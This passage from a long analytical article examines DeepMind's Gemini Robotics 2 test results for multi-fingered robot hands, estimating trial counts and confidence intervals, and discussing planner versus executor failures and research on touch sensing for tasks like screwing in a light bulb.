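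The charts don't define it either, because they include no human score. Most adults can presumably screw in a bulb or close a ziplock bag nearly every time, so a comparison with bare hands would add little. A score for a person teleoperating the SharpaWave hands would be more useful. If that person screwed in the bulb in 90 percent of trials, the hands would clearly be good enough, and most of the robot's failures would come from the model. If the person managed only 40 percent, the hands or the operator's controls would be the more likely problem, and a better model might not help much.

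Rao also said that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who can adjust after one or two mistakes. A person who starts a bulb crooked will feel it jam, back it out and start the next one straighter, so the person's score should rise over a series of trials. DeepMind ran its tests with one checkpoint, whose weights don't change between trials. The robot can correct its movement within a trial as new camera images arrive, but it doesn't learn from a failure in one trial to do better in the next. Its 36 percent success rate is likely to stay about the same, under the same conditions, until DeepMind trains the model again.

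It is unclear how much retraining that would take. On-Device 2 needs about 200 examples to adapt to a new robot. Even that is many more than Rao's one or two mistakes, though learning to use a new body is a bigger job than correcting one faulty movement.

All eleven figures describe version 2, which was DeepMind's latest VLA for just over three months. Version 2.5 succeeded it, and Google DeepMind says on the new model's page that it "unlocks human-level dexterity" with 22-degree-of-freedom hands, a goal Rao had called distant in July.

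## How much the success rates can prove

A success rate of 36 percent can come from 9 successes in 25 trials or from 360 in 1,000. Readers need the number of trials to judge how precise the figure is, and the test conditions to judge whether it would hold in another room.

### What DeepMind disclosed about its tests

| Information | Why it matters | July 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | With few trials, luck can move the rate a long way | Not given |
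| Success criterion | Scorers may disagree about a half-closed bag | Only the name of the task |
| Time limit | A longer limit leaves room for second tries | Not given |
| Starting positions | A bulb held over the socket is easier than one lying on a table | Not given |
| Unseen objects or rooms | Robots usually do better with familiar ones | Not given |
| Human help and resets | A person may straighten the bag after a slip | Not given |
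| Training on the same task | Practice raises the score | Not given by DeepMind, though Engadget reports it for the tasks in the main video |

The right-hand column describes the text of Parada's launch post. The charts could contain small print, but neither humanoid.guide nor Utomo mentions any. DeepMind did name the robot and hand used for each task.

A technical report would normally supply the missing details. DeepMind's web page for *Gemini Robotics 1.5* linked to a model card and a technical report. For version 2, there are model cards for the planner (ER 2) and the small on-device model (On-Device 2), but apparently none for the main VLA, and the only technical report Parada links to is about safety. The ER 2 card refers readers to the figures in the release post for its evaluation procedures. The On-Device 2 card lists the kinds of change DeepMind tested, such as new scenes and new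 instructions, but gives no trial counts.

Such gaps are common in robotics. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 learning-based methods for multi-fingered hands and found a trial count for only 70. Ninety-eight stated a success criterion, but no two used the same one. In November, DeepMind gave neither the number of trials nor the duration of the task for its factory pilot, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

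Without a stated criterion for success, even honest scorers can disagree about the same run. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes three researchers watching a robot pour ice into a sink. The robot then hesitated, put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two researchers called the run a failure and the third called it a success. Scorers would probably also disagree about a ziplock bag sealed except for its last centimetre.

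### The probable number of trials

The five SharpaWave success rates are 92, 44, 40, 36 and 32 percent. All are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests that DeepMind may have run each task 25 times, with 23, 11, 10, 9 and 8 successes.

The figure of 25 trials is an inference, since 50 or 100 trials could also produce these rates. But 50 trials can give any even percentage, so the chance of all five rates being multiples of four would be about 1 in 32. With 100 trials, it would be about 1 in 1,000. Twenty-five is the best guess unless DeepMind rounded the figures or averaged several tests. The figures on the On-Device 2 card suggest tests of a similar size, because they would fit 15 trials on one robot and 45 on another.

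The whole-body figures don't fit 25 trials. If they come from plain counts of successes, the smallest numbers of trials that could give 76.3 percent for the shelf, 68.4 percent for the table and 45.7 percent for the floor are 38, 19 and 35. If DeepMind ran 38 trials each for the shelf and the table, the two results would differ by only three successes, so the robot's oddly better score at the shelf may just be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the larger gap between shelf and floor, even with only 38 and 35 trials.

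### The margin of error

A robot that would succeed 40 percent of the time in an endless series of trials won't succeed in exactly 10 of every 25. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how far the observed rate could be from that long-run rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot control programs automatically, uses it for tests of ten trials each. Its two ends are:

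(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The term p(1 − p)/n measures how much the rate would vary by chance between sets of n trials. The terms with z² move the middle of the interval towards 50 percent, because a small sample can easily produce an extreme rate. These terms shrink towards zero as n grows.

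For screwing in a bulb, p is 0.36 and n is 25. The first part of the numerator is 0.36 + 0.077 = 0.437, the part after the ± is 0.203, and the divisor is 1.154. The interval runs from 0.234 / 1.154, or 20 percent, to 0.640 / 1.154, or 55 percent. If DeepMind repeated the 25-trial test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the long-run success rate.

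A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when the success rate is near 0 or 100 percent. For unscrewing, it would give a range of 81 to 103 percent.

| Task | Successes, if there were 25 trials | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a bulb | 23 | 75–98% |
| Tie a trash bag | 11 | 27–63% |
| Ziplock bag | 10 | 23–59% |
| Screw in a bulb | 9 | 20–55% |
| Dustpan | 8 | 17–52% |

The difference in success rates between unscrewing and screwing in is unlikely to be due to chance. There are 20 points between the two intervals. If the robot were equally good at both tasks, a difference this large would appear in fewer than one in 10,000 pairs of 25-trial tests.

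The trials are too few to rank the four weaker tasks. The robot succeeded three more times at tying a bag than at using a dustpan, but two equally hard tasks would differ by at least that much about half the time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly warns that success rates of 60 and 70 percent over 20 trials may differ only by chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between 44 and 32 percent, DeepMind would need about 250 trials of each task.

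The intervals for all four weaker tasks also extend above 50 percent, so the data for any one of them don't rule out that the robot succeeds more often than it fails. The combined data are stronger evidence. The robot succeeded in 38 of the 100 trials, which gives an interval of 29 to 48 percent for its average success rate over the four tasks. That average is very probably below half, even though one or two of the individual rates may not be.

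*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot control models, recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about individual tasks. Near a 50 percent success rate, the margin of error is about 30 points either way with ten trials and about 10 with 100. Even 20 successes in 20 trials leave a lower limit of 83.2 percent on the true success rate, according to *Physical AI*. Demonstrating a success rate of at least 99 percent, at 95 percent confidence, would take about 300 trials without a failure.

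### What the margin of error leaves out

The Wilson interval accounts for chance variation under fixed conditions, but not for a change of lamp, lighting or room. Kress-Gazit and colleagues, who work at Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, tested a pair of robot arms folding a T-shirt. From four starting positions, one trained model succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After the lab was reorganised, the same model failed all eight runs from the same positions. The interval for the first result is 43 to 82 percent, well above the zero percent success rate in the later runs.

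The shirt test also shows why 25 trials may provide less evidence than 25 independent trials would. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two models five times from each of five starting positions. The models' overall success rates were close, at 72 and 80 percent, but both always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from another. A fifth run from an easy position adds little information to the first four.

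DeepMind may have organised its trials in the same way, since five positions with five runs each also makes 25. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per position and ρ is the correlation between runs from the same position. With m = 5 and, as an illustration, ρ = 0.5, the 25 trials would count as only about eight independent ones. The interval for screwing in a bulb would widen to about 13–68 percent and the one for unscrewing to about 59–99 percent. The intervals would then overlap, making luck a more plausible explanation for the gap. Nobody outside DeepMind can make this correction properly without the list of starting positions.

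### Replacing a bulb, with and without retries

The estimated success rate for replacing a bulb is 33 percent (0.92 × 0.36, with one try at each step), but with 25 trials of each step, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18 to 51 percent. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from screwing in the bulb.

The estimate also assumes that the two steps are independent. A lamp at an awkward angle would make both steps harder, so more of the failures would fall on the same lamps and the combined success rate would be slightly higher than the estimate.

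The more steps a job has, the less likely it is to succeed, because the success rates of the steps multiply. A job with ten steps, each as reliable as unscrewing a bulb (92 percent), would succeed without a retry 43 percent of the time (0.92^10).

Retries can recover much of the loss if the failure doesn't ruin the object. A dropped bulb may break, and a thin bag may tear while the robot pulls the knot tight. Suppose a fraction b of failed attempts to screw in the new bulb end the job. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p and leads to another with probability r = (1 − p)(1 − b). The chance of success within k attempts is p(1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)). The table below multiplies this by 0.92, the chance of removing the old bulb in one attempt.

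| Failed tries that end the job | 1 try at the new bulb | 2 tries | 3 tries | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 54% | 68% | 92% |
| A quarter | 33% | 49% | 57% | 64% |
| Half | 33% | 44% | 47% | 49% |
| All | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If failures do no damage, three tries double the success rate. If half the failures ruin the bulb, the robot still fails slightly more often than it succeeds, even with unlimited tries. A spare bulb helps only if the broken one hasn't left glass in the socket, and replacing a torn bag still leaves the spilled contents to pick up. DeepMind hasn't published how its failed trials ended, so we don't know which row of the table applies.

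The calculation also generously assumes that the robot detects each failure and that later tries are as likely to succeed as the first. The 36 percent may already include some second tries.

A test can measure the effect of retries directly. *LEAF* (2026), a study of whether AI agents that control robots notice and fix their own failures, reports success on the first attempt separately from success within three attempts, over 120 versions of 40 tasks. After a failure, the testers restored the starting scene for 34 of the tasks. For the other six, the agent had to continue from the scene as the failed attempt had left it. Those six are closer to use in a home, where nobody resets the scene for the robot.

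### Better designs for robot tests

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing down the success criterion before the trials begin and having someone who didn't write it do the scoring, since a newcomer notices ambiguities more easily. The people who recorded the training examples shouldn't run the tests either, because they know how to place the objects so that the robot does well and may do so without meaning to.

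To compare two models, the testers should alternate between them in one session, from matched starting positions, without the scorer knowing which model is running. Hiding the model's identity prevents a scorer who expects the new model to win from scoring it more leniently. DeepMind could use this method to compare version 2 with version 2.5. It wouldn't work for comparing unscrewing a bulb with screwing one in, because the scorer can see which way the bulb is turning.

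The main argument against large tests is the cost of real trials. Sequential testing reduces that cost by letting testers check results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary statistical test, each extra check would be another chance for luck to produce a false difference, so a sequential test sets its stopping rule in advance to allow for repeated checks. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for comparing robot control models that uses between 10 and 50 trials and needs up to 32 percent fewer than an alternative with the same error control and power. It can stop early when one model is clearly better, but detecting a small difference still takes many trials.

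Scoring each stage of a task gives testers more information from each trial. In a pancake test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one model picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 runs, but it lifted the pancake afterwards in only five and completed the whole task in only four. The stage scores show that the model mainly needs to improve at lifting the pancake, which the overall success rate of 17 percent doesn't reveal. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to scores like these, so testers can use both methods together.

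Stage scores would be especially useful for the light bulb task. DeepMind could report how often the robot held the bulb, lined it up, caught the thread and tightened it. Engineers would then know whether to work on the robot's aim or its grip, which they can't tell from the 36 percent figure alone.

### Are a company's own tests worthless?

DeepMind chose the tasks, trained the model, ran the trials and scored them, and humanoid.guide notes that the release contains no independent results. One could reasonably call the figures advertising. They are nearly useless for comparison with other companies' robots, which do different tests, and results from the reorganised lab show that they are a poor guide to how well a robot would work in someone's home.

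The objection is much weaker against the low scores. Most of the ways a developer can bias a test, such as using familiar objects, good lighting and lenient scoring, raise the success rate. DeepMind could also have left the dustpan off the chart. So a published rate of 36 percent is good evidence that the robot was unreliable at the task, and it would probably do worse with a socket it had never seen. Low scores could help DeepMind by making its next model look better, but they also gave critics material on launch day.

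Comparisons within DeepMind's own tests are also fairly robust. A generous scorer or a well-lit room would raise the success rates on both bulb tasks, so much of the bias cancels in the comparison. Some may remain, because it is easier to tell that a bulb is out of its socket than that it is properly in. But a strict definition of "in" could produce a 56-point gap only by turning a great many near-successes into failures.

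The high scores deserve more suspicion. An insertion rate of 89.6 percent could reflect real skill or weeks of practice with the same parts, and the published information doesn't show which. DeepMind could easily settle part of this by releasing uncut recordings of the five SharpaWave tasks, which took only 125 trials if the 25-trial inference is right. Outsiders could then apply their own criterion for success and count the retries. The recordings still wouldn't show what was in the training data. DeepMind would also have to publish the number of training examples for each task, or let outsiders test the robot with objects they supply, such as their own light bulb.

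## DeepMind's tests of the planning model and of new robot bodies

Two other sets of results from DeepMind's July release help show where failures began, which its eleven success rates don't. In one, DeepMind kept the same planning model, ER 2, and changed the person or system that carried out its instructions. In the other, it trained On-Device 2, the smaller VLA, on increasing amounts of data from robots the model had never controlled.

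### One planner, three executors

In the first test, ER 2 directed a VLA on a real robot, a VLA on a simulated robot, and a person teleoperating a robot. DeepMind gave the same test to ER 1.6, the planner that Google DeepMind (2026) had released in April. Hansen and Xu write that ER 2 did better in all three modes, but they put the scores in a chart. Utomo copied them out:

| Who or what carried out the instructions | ER 1.6 | ER 2 |
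|---|---|---|
| A person teleoperating the robot | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| A VLA on a real robot | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| A VLA on a simulated robot | 37.4% | 42.9% |

A run probably resembles the example in Google's developer guide *Task orchestration*. There the planner calls the robot's functions in rounds and receives the results of each round before the next, until it has no more calls to make or reaches the 15-round limit. In DeepMind's test, a call would send an instruction in words, such as "pick up the bag", to either the VLA or the operator. Hansen and Xu don't list the tasks, the number of runs or the scoring rule.

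The score was 14 points higher when a person took the VLA's place. If the tasks were the same, the executor must account for the difference, because the planner didn't change. For a rough estimate of how much each part matters, suppose that the person never makes a mistake and that a run succeeds only if both the planner and the executor succeed. The planner then succeeds in 74 percent of runs, and the VLA completes 81 percent of those (60 / 74). On these assumptions, a perfect VLA would raise the score from 60 to 74 percent and a perfect planner would raise it to 81 percent, so planning is the slightly bigger problem.

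The older planner's scores fit fairly well with the assumption that each executor fails on a fixed share of well-planned runs. With ER 1.6, the real VLA scored 76 percent as high as the operator, compared with 81 percent with ER 2. The simulated VLA's ratio barely changed, from 59 to 58 percent.

The split was similar in the previous generation, where bad plans and the VLA each accounted for 9 points of the 22 percent failure rate. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* attributes the other 4 points to steps that the system ended too early or too late. The planner also decides when a step is finished, so it was responsible for 13 of the 22 points, or 59 percent. In the 2026 test, 26 of the 40 points lost with the real VLA, or 65 percent, were still lost when a person took over.

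The VLA wasn't running, so it can't have caused those 26 points. Some may come from a wrong plan or from wrongly judging that a step was finished. Others may come from the operator's slips, awkward remote controls, or a robot that can't physically do the job. If DeepMind gave partial credit, as it did in the main tests of version 1.5's planner, 26 percent is also not the share of runs that failed.

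The 14-point gap doesn't purely reflect differences in movement either. Utomo points out that a person can interpret an ambiguous instruction and recover from a bad grasp. If the instruction is "put it on the shelf" and there are two shelves, an operator will probably choose the sensible one, while a VLA may not. The gap then overstates how much better the person is at moving the robot, because it also includes the benefit of correcting the planner's mistake. Hansen and Xu don't say whether operators had to follow the instructions literally.

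Chance may also explain some of the gap. If the real-robot scores are plain success rates, the smallest test that fits both models' scores is 35 runs per model, with 21 successes for ER 2 and 17 for ER 1.6. The 95 percent interval for ER 2 would then run from 44 to 74 percent, just reaching the operator's score. DeepMind may have done many more runs, which would make chance a less likely explanation.

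These results don't apply directly to the light bulb task. A VLA that completes 81 percent of well-planned jobs must be very reliable at each step, succeeding about 96 percent of the time if a job has five steps and allows no retries. Most of the test's steps must therefore have been much easier than screwing in a bulb, which the VLA manages 36 percent of the time. Screwing in a bulb is a short job that needs little planning, so most of the failures probably come from the VLA or the hand.

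The simulated VLA scored 17 points lower than the real one. Simulators only approximate friction and contact, and their images differ from a real camera's, but the simulated tasks may also have been harder. Abdolmaleki and colleagues ran more than 90 percent of their test episodes in simulation while developing version 1.5, because models ranked in the same order there as on real robots. A simulator can rank models correctly and still misestimate their success rates, so the 42.9 percent is more useful for comparing ER 2 with ER 1.6 than for predicting how often a real robot will succeed.

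### Judging whether a bag is tied

In Google's example, the robot functions are stand-ins that print a line of text and always return "success". After nine calls, the model reports that it has put a blue block in an orange bowl, although there is no robot. That is fine for teaching programmers how the loop works, but with a real robot the planner has to check the cameras, because a VLA can finish its movements and leave the bag open.

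DeepMind tests this ability in two main ways. In success detection, the model must determine from images and the instruction whether the robot has done the task. In progress classification, it must place the robot's progress on the task in one of five brackets, from 0–20 to 80–100 percent. Utomo copied the scores for ER 2, ER 1.6 and three general-purpose models: Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

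| Model | Success detection, images | Success detection, video | Progress classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER 2 | 87.7% | 82.4% | 57.4% |
| ER 1.6 | 82.9% | 76.0% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.3% | 75.4% | 43.9% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 81.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 83.1% | 74.7% | 46.2% |

ER 2 has the best score in every column, but it leads Opus 5 by only 1.4 points on video and misjudges more than one video in six. Hansen and Xu say that video lets the model catch spills, slips and misalignments that a still image might not show. All five models still scored lower on video than on images, perhaps because the video test contains harder cases.

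If ER 2 classifies an unfinished step as finished, the robot moves on too early and may, for example, lift a bag that is still open and spill the contents. The robot repeats finished work if ER 2 makes the opposite error, so it may pull at a good knot until the plastic tears. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each error happens.

The balance depends on how good the VLA is at the task. Suppose that ER 2 checks once after each attempt and is right 82.4 percent of the time about finished and unfinished jobs alike. In 100 attempts to tie a trash bag, the VLA succeeds 44 times. ER 2 would correctly accept about 36 of those and make the robot repeat the other eight. It would also accept about 10 of the 56 failures, so roughly one in five of the bags it accepts would be open. In 100 attempts to unscrew a bulb, where the VLA succeeds 92 times, ER 2 would accept only one or two failures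 but cause about 16 unnecessary repeats.

Missed failures also make retries less useful. With three tries at screwing in a bulb, a robot that detects every failure would succeed 74 percent of the time, if the failures do no damage. If it missed 17.6 percent of its failures, it would succeed about 65 percent of the time, because it would sometimes stop trying while the bulb was still loose.

The 57.4 percent for progress classification may be better than it looks. Guessing would score 20 percent if the brackets were equally common, and the published score counts small and large errors equally. Putting a task at 79 percent complete instead of 81 is close enough to be useful, but it lowers the score as much as putting a half-tied knot in the top bracket, which is a real problem. Hansen and Xu also don't explain how DeepMind decided what counts as 60 percent of the way through a task, which is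 far from obvious for a knot.

In a related test, moment finding, the model has to identify when something happens. Google's *Video understanding* gives a knot being tied as an example. ER 2 scored 91.3 percent, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of one second hardly matters for a bag, but it could make a robot overfill a cup. In the sample code in Google's guide, the model analyses a finished recording, so it can see what happened after the knot was tied. A working robot has to decide without seeing what happens next.

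Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested live judgement for version 1.5 separately. They ran each model five times per second of video, simulated its thinking time and scored its latest answer. Slow models did badly because the scene had often changed by the time they answered. Hansen and Xu don't say whether ER 2's success detection scores come from a test like this. Utomo found that the live version of ER 2 accepts at most one image per second, so it could miss a quick slip between two images.

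Even a fast model can't evaluate what the cameras don't show. In one example from Abdolmaleki and colleagues, a robot puts biscuits on a shelf, and no single camera shows enough to confirm success. A knot behind five robot fingers can be just as hard to see.

### Training On-Device 2 on new robots

For the second set of results, DeepMind trained On-Device 2 and its predecessor on two robots that neither model had encountered before post-training: the SO101, a small, inexpensive arm, and a two-armed robot from Dexmate. It measured how the success rate changed as the average hours per task increased. DeepMind's model card calls this a "data scaling evaluation", so the hours are probably hours of recorded examples.

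| Robot | Model | Least data | Most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| SO101 | Predecessor | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |
| Dexmate | Predecessor | 13.3% | 33.3% |

On the SO101, the new model's initial success rate matched the old model's final rate. The difference between the models is probably real even if DeepMind ran only 15 trials per point. If the models were equally good, a final result of eight successes against one would occur by chance in fewer than 2 percent of such comparisons. The new model's exact final success rate is much less certain, since eight successes in 15 trials give a confidence interval of 30 to 75 percent. For Dexmate, 34 successes in 45 trials would give an interval of 61 to 86 percent.

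Parada said that the model adapts in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The two figures are consistent, because 200 one-minute examples would take a little over three hours to record. But the curves show that a robot can still be unreliable after the model adapts. With the most data DeepMind tried, On-Device 2 failed 47 percent of the time on the SO101 and 24 percent on Dexmate.

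It is also unclear whether the few hours cover the whole robot or just one task. Parada refers to "a few hours of data" in one place and a few hours of "adaptation time" in another, while Google DeepMind promises "just a few hours of training" on its product page. The graphs show hours per task. If each task needs three hours of examples, ten tasks would need 30 hours. The card's written description of the graphs doesn't give the hours at either end, so it doesn't show what success rate 200 examples would produce.

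The predecessor's record is a reason for caution. When Google DeepMind (2025) released that model in June 2025, it said the model could adapt to new tasks with "as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations". DeepMind tested it on seven dexterous tasks, including zipping up a lunch box and pouring salad dressing, and reported that it beat the best rival on-device model. A year later, the same model scored 6.7 and 33.3 percent on the two new robots. Learning a new task is different from learning a new body, so these results don't contradict the claim, but they do show that a model can learn new tasks quickly and still barely adapt to a new body.

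According to its model card, On-Device 2 is limited on robots with many degrees of freedom and on tasks unlike those in its training data. The product page says that the model can "adapt to a variety of new objects and situations", but this doesn't mean that it can do unfamiliar tasks without further training. Parada's claim that it copes with "drastically different" degrees of freedom doesn't mean that it copes with a large number of them. DeepMind tested it mainly on two-armed robots that stand in one place.

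The learning curves are therefore weak evidence about five-fingered hands. They do show that a low score on unfamiliar hardware can reflect a shortage of examples, since On-Device 2 improved by 47 points on the SO101 and 51 on Dexmate with more data. The model also matters, because the older one gained much less from the same training hours. DeepMind hasn't published a similar curve for the main VLA and the SharpaWave hand. If the bulb score kept rising with more examples, the obvious remedy would be more teleoperation, but if it levelled off near 36 percent, engineers would have to examine the model's design, the hand or its sensors.

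## Research on what makes multi-fingered hands hard to control

DeepMind has not published a breakdown of why its five-fingered hands failed. Experiments at other laboratories suggest several causes, but applying them to DeepMind's robot is inference.

The closest experiment used the same hands. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted two SharpaWave hands to a two-armed robot on a fixed base and tested it on 12 delicate tasks. In one, the robot had to pick up a light bulb with its left hand, pass it to its right, hold down the lamp base and screw in the bulb until it lit. The team's best model scored 35 out of 100 on this task, its lowest score on any of the 12.

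The score includes partial credit. A trial earned 10 points for picking up the bulb, 20 for passing it over, 10 for steadying the base, 40 for catching the thread and 20 for lighting the lamp. With an average of 35 over 16 trials, at most five trials, or 31 percent, can have been complete successes. The robot must also have failed at some of the early steps, because the first three are worth 40 points together. DeepMind's robot did slightly better, at 36 percent, but it may have started with the bulb already in its fingers. Two teams with different models both found the task hard, so a fault specific to DeepMind's model is a less likely explanation.

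### From the first grip to the last turn

The robot first needs a grip from which its fingers can turn the bulb. A hand with 22 degrees of freedom can hold a bulb in many ways, and one badly placed finger can tilt it. Niu and colleagues saw this kind of error when their robot had to slide open one compartment of a box. Its thumb was slightly too low, so it also touched the next lid and opened both.

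Next, the robot has to line up the bulb with the socket. The cameras see least at this point because the bulb covers the opening and the fingers cover much of the bulb. *In-the-Wild Compliant Manipulation with UMI-FT* (2026) describes this problem for a bayonet bulb, which has small pins that must drop into slots in the socket. The bulb hid the slot, so the robot couldn't rely on vision. It pressed the bulb gently against the rim and rotated it until the pin slid in. People often start a screw thread by feel in much the same way.

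That robot held the bulb in a gripper, so hidden contact isn't only a problem for hands with fingers. The robot also had to apply the right amount of force. The socket's spring originally pushed back with 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a three-kilogram object, which was too much for the equipment, so the researchers shortened the spring to halve the force.

In the failed bulb trial that Niu and colleagues describe, the robot knocked the bulb against the base instead of inserting it. They blame poor visual alignment and say that moving too fast can cause such collisions.

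Once the thread catches, the robot has to turn the bulb and follow it down, which for an ordinary household bulb means three to four millimetres per turn. If the wrist stays too high, the fingers pull against the thread, and if it drops too quickly, they press on the glass and may tilt the bulb. Some fingers also have to keep the bulb steady whenever the hand shifts its grip. *FACT* (2026) includes a similar task in which two robot hands remove a screw with a screwdriver. One hand must press lightly along the screw, turn and regrasp repeatedly, while the other resists the twisting force.

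Small errors add up over many grips. If each stroke of the fingers turns the bulb by 60 degrees, two full turns take 12 strokes. A robot that gets each stroke right 95 percent of the time would complete all 12 only 54 percent of the time. But DeepMind's robot unscrewed bulbs in 92 percent of trials. If unscrewing also took 12 strokes, each stroke would have to succeed 99.3 percent of the time. Shifting grip is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, unless the fingers slip much more before the thread holds the bulb.

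Finally, the robot has to stop when the bulb is tight. A camera can show that the lamp has lit, if the power is on, but it can't directly show how hard the fingers are twisting. Without a measure of force, the robot may stop too early or overtighten the bulb.

### Whether extra joints are the problem

The July charts couldn't show whether the SharpaWave hand's many degrees of freedom made it less reliable than a gripper. *DexSuite* (Houssaini, He and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison in simulation, testing a gripper and a 16-degree-of-freedom Allegro hand on the same five tasks: reaching, lifting, pushing, picking and placing, and stacking. For each device and task, the researchers trained six kinds of model on 50 examples and ran each model 150 times.

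Both devices succeeded 47 percent of the time on average across all tasks and models. The hand did better at pushing with all six models, while the gripper did better at lifting with four of them. This is evidence against Utomo's conclusion that extra degrees of freedom led to worse results, at least on tasks easy enough for a gripper.

The hands did much worse when the job required precision. The best model placed a drill on its target in 50 percent of runs, and in a separate set of runs, 48 percent failed at the final alignment. Houssaini and colleagues also simulated the SharpaWave hand on two harder jobs, spraying paint from a can and toasting bread. No model succeeded more than 1 percent of the time, even with 200 examples. These were small models trained from scratch, so their near-zero scores are weak evidence of how a large VLA would perform. The alignment failures are more relevant,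 because a bulb needs a similar final adjustment.

There is also evidence that the hands are physically capable of the bulb task. Niu and colleagues trained their model on about 100 examples that people recorded by teleoperating the SharpaWave hands. The team doesn't report how many attempts the operators needed, so we can't use their success rate to tell whether failures come from the model or the hand. In *Doing More with Less* (2026), a person teleoperating a mechanically simpler five-fingered hand turned a bulb within the fingers, screwed it into a socket and switched on the light. That hand has fewer independently controlled joints, so the number of joints probably isn't what limits DeepMind's robot.

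### What touch sensors add

Niu and colleagues gave their model a rough equivalent of the touch that lets a person feel a thread catch without seeing it. Sensors in the SharpaWave's fingertips measure force and how far the soft surface has bent. The model plans 16 small movements from the camera images, then revises the plan after every four using the latest touch readings. When the researchers removed the touch inputs, the score on the bulb task fell from 35 to 20.

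With 16 trials, that difference could be luck. Touch raised the score on all six tasks in the comparison, and the average from 42 to 65, which is stronger evidence that it helps.

Simply connecting touch sensors to an existing VLA doesn't reliably help. *3DTouch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding touch readings to two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence, π0.5 and its predecessor, π0. The tests used an XHand, a five-fingered hand with 120 force sensors per finger. Each model had 20 trials on each of five tasks, which included putting a funnel into a flask and a plug into a socket. Only a fully completed task counted as a success.

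| Model and test | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|
| T-Rex, six tasks, partial credit | 42 | 65 |
| π0.5, 12 tasks in the T-Rex tests, partial credit | 17 | 6 |
| π0, five tasks in the 3DTouch tests | 23% | 31% |
| π0.5, five tasks in the 3DTouch tests | 44% | 43% |

The average for π0.5 in the 3DTouch tests doesn't show how much its results changed on individual tasks. Its success rate rose from 20 to 40 percent on pressing a pipette plunger but fell from 75 to 30 percent on pressing a button. In the T-Rex tests, its bulb score dropped from 11 to zero.

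The likely reason is that the VLA had learned from images and movements before it received any touch data. It then had about 100 examples of each task to learn what hundreds of new numbers meant. Zhang and colleagues made this easier by placing each touch reading on the same 3D map as the surrounding objects, so the model could relate pressure on a finger to the edge of the flask beside it. They also supplied the distances between the fingers and the objects. The full system, built on π0, succeeded in 65 percent of trials, compared with 45 percent for the best rival.

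Touch accounts for only part of that gain. A version with the 3D map but no touch or distances scored 46 percent, and adding touch raised this to 53. When the researchers recorded the sensors' positions relative to the hand instead of the room, the score was 42 percent, and the robot tended to keep pressing against the flask. Differences of this size could be chance in 100 trials, although the 20-point lead over the best rival probably isn't. The system also needs a 3D model of each object in advance, which is easier to supply for a laboratory flask than for the varied objects in a kitchen.

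Turning, unlike alignment, can work without cameras. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) had an XHand fasten nuts of four shapes using only its joint positions and touch sensors. The robot got 58 percent of the way on average with current joint positions alone, and 97 percent with touch and a short history of readings. Joint positions can also serve as a crude sense of touch, because a finger that stops short of its target has probably met resistance.

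DeepMind's VLA may have only this crude version, since DeepMind hasn't listed touch readings among the model's inputs. If the model doesn't use the SharpaWave's fingertip sensors, it lacks information that would probably help with the thread. DeepMind would still have to train it to use that information, as the π0.5 results show.

### Why good examples are hard to record

A VLA that learns by imitation needs examples of correct finger movements. The operators in the T-Rex study wore gloves that tracked their fingertips, and software converted the positions into joint angles for the robot. The conversion is imperfect because a robot hand has different proportions from a human one. A movement that rolls a bulb between a person's fingers may leave one of the robot's fingers not touching the bulb.

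In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes a list of further problems from Benjie Holson, a colleague at the warehouse robot company Robust.AI. Operators usually get no force feedback from the robot's wrists and no sense of touch from its hands, and they find it hard to do more with the fingers than open and close them. From watching videos, Holson estimates that the resulting precision is one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but not to fit a light bulb into its socket.

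Hsieh and colleagues avoided much of this by having the robot learn the finger motion in simulation, so the operator didn't have to control the fingers. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated hand to turn an object. Thread contact is difficult to simulate, so they replaced the thread with a simple hinge. The hand learned to rotate the nut and shift its grip, but not how the nut moves along a real bolt. An operator then steered the real robot's wrist with a joystick and switched the learned finger motion on and off. The researchers trained the final model on recordings of this, which included real touch data.

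The method produced a reliable turning skill, but the simulated nut was already attached to its base. So Hsieh and colleagues' robot practised something closer to the easy part of DeepMind's bulb task than to finding the start of the thread.

In *LodeStar*, Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025) used simulation for the whole bulb task. Their robot had to pick up a bulb, turn it around in a multi-fingered hand and screw it in until it lit, using depth cameras but no touch sensing. They first trained a model to imitate human examples, then trained a second network in simulation to correct the first model's mistakes. They added successful simulated runs to the real examples for the final round of training. They then tested the robot from a wider range of starting positions than in the main tests.

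| Training | Bulb successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| 15 human examples | 0 |
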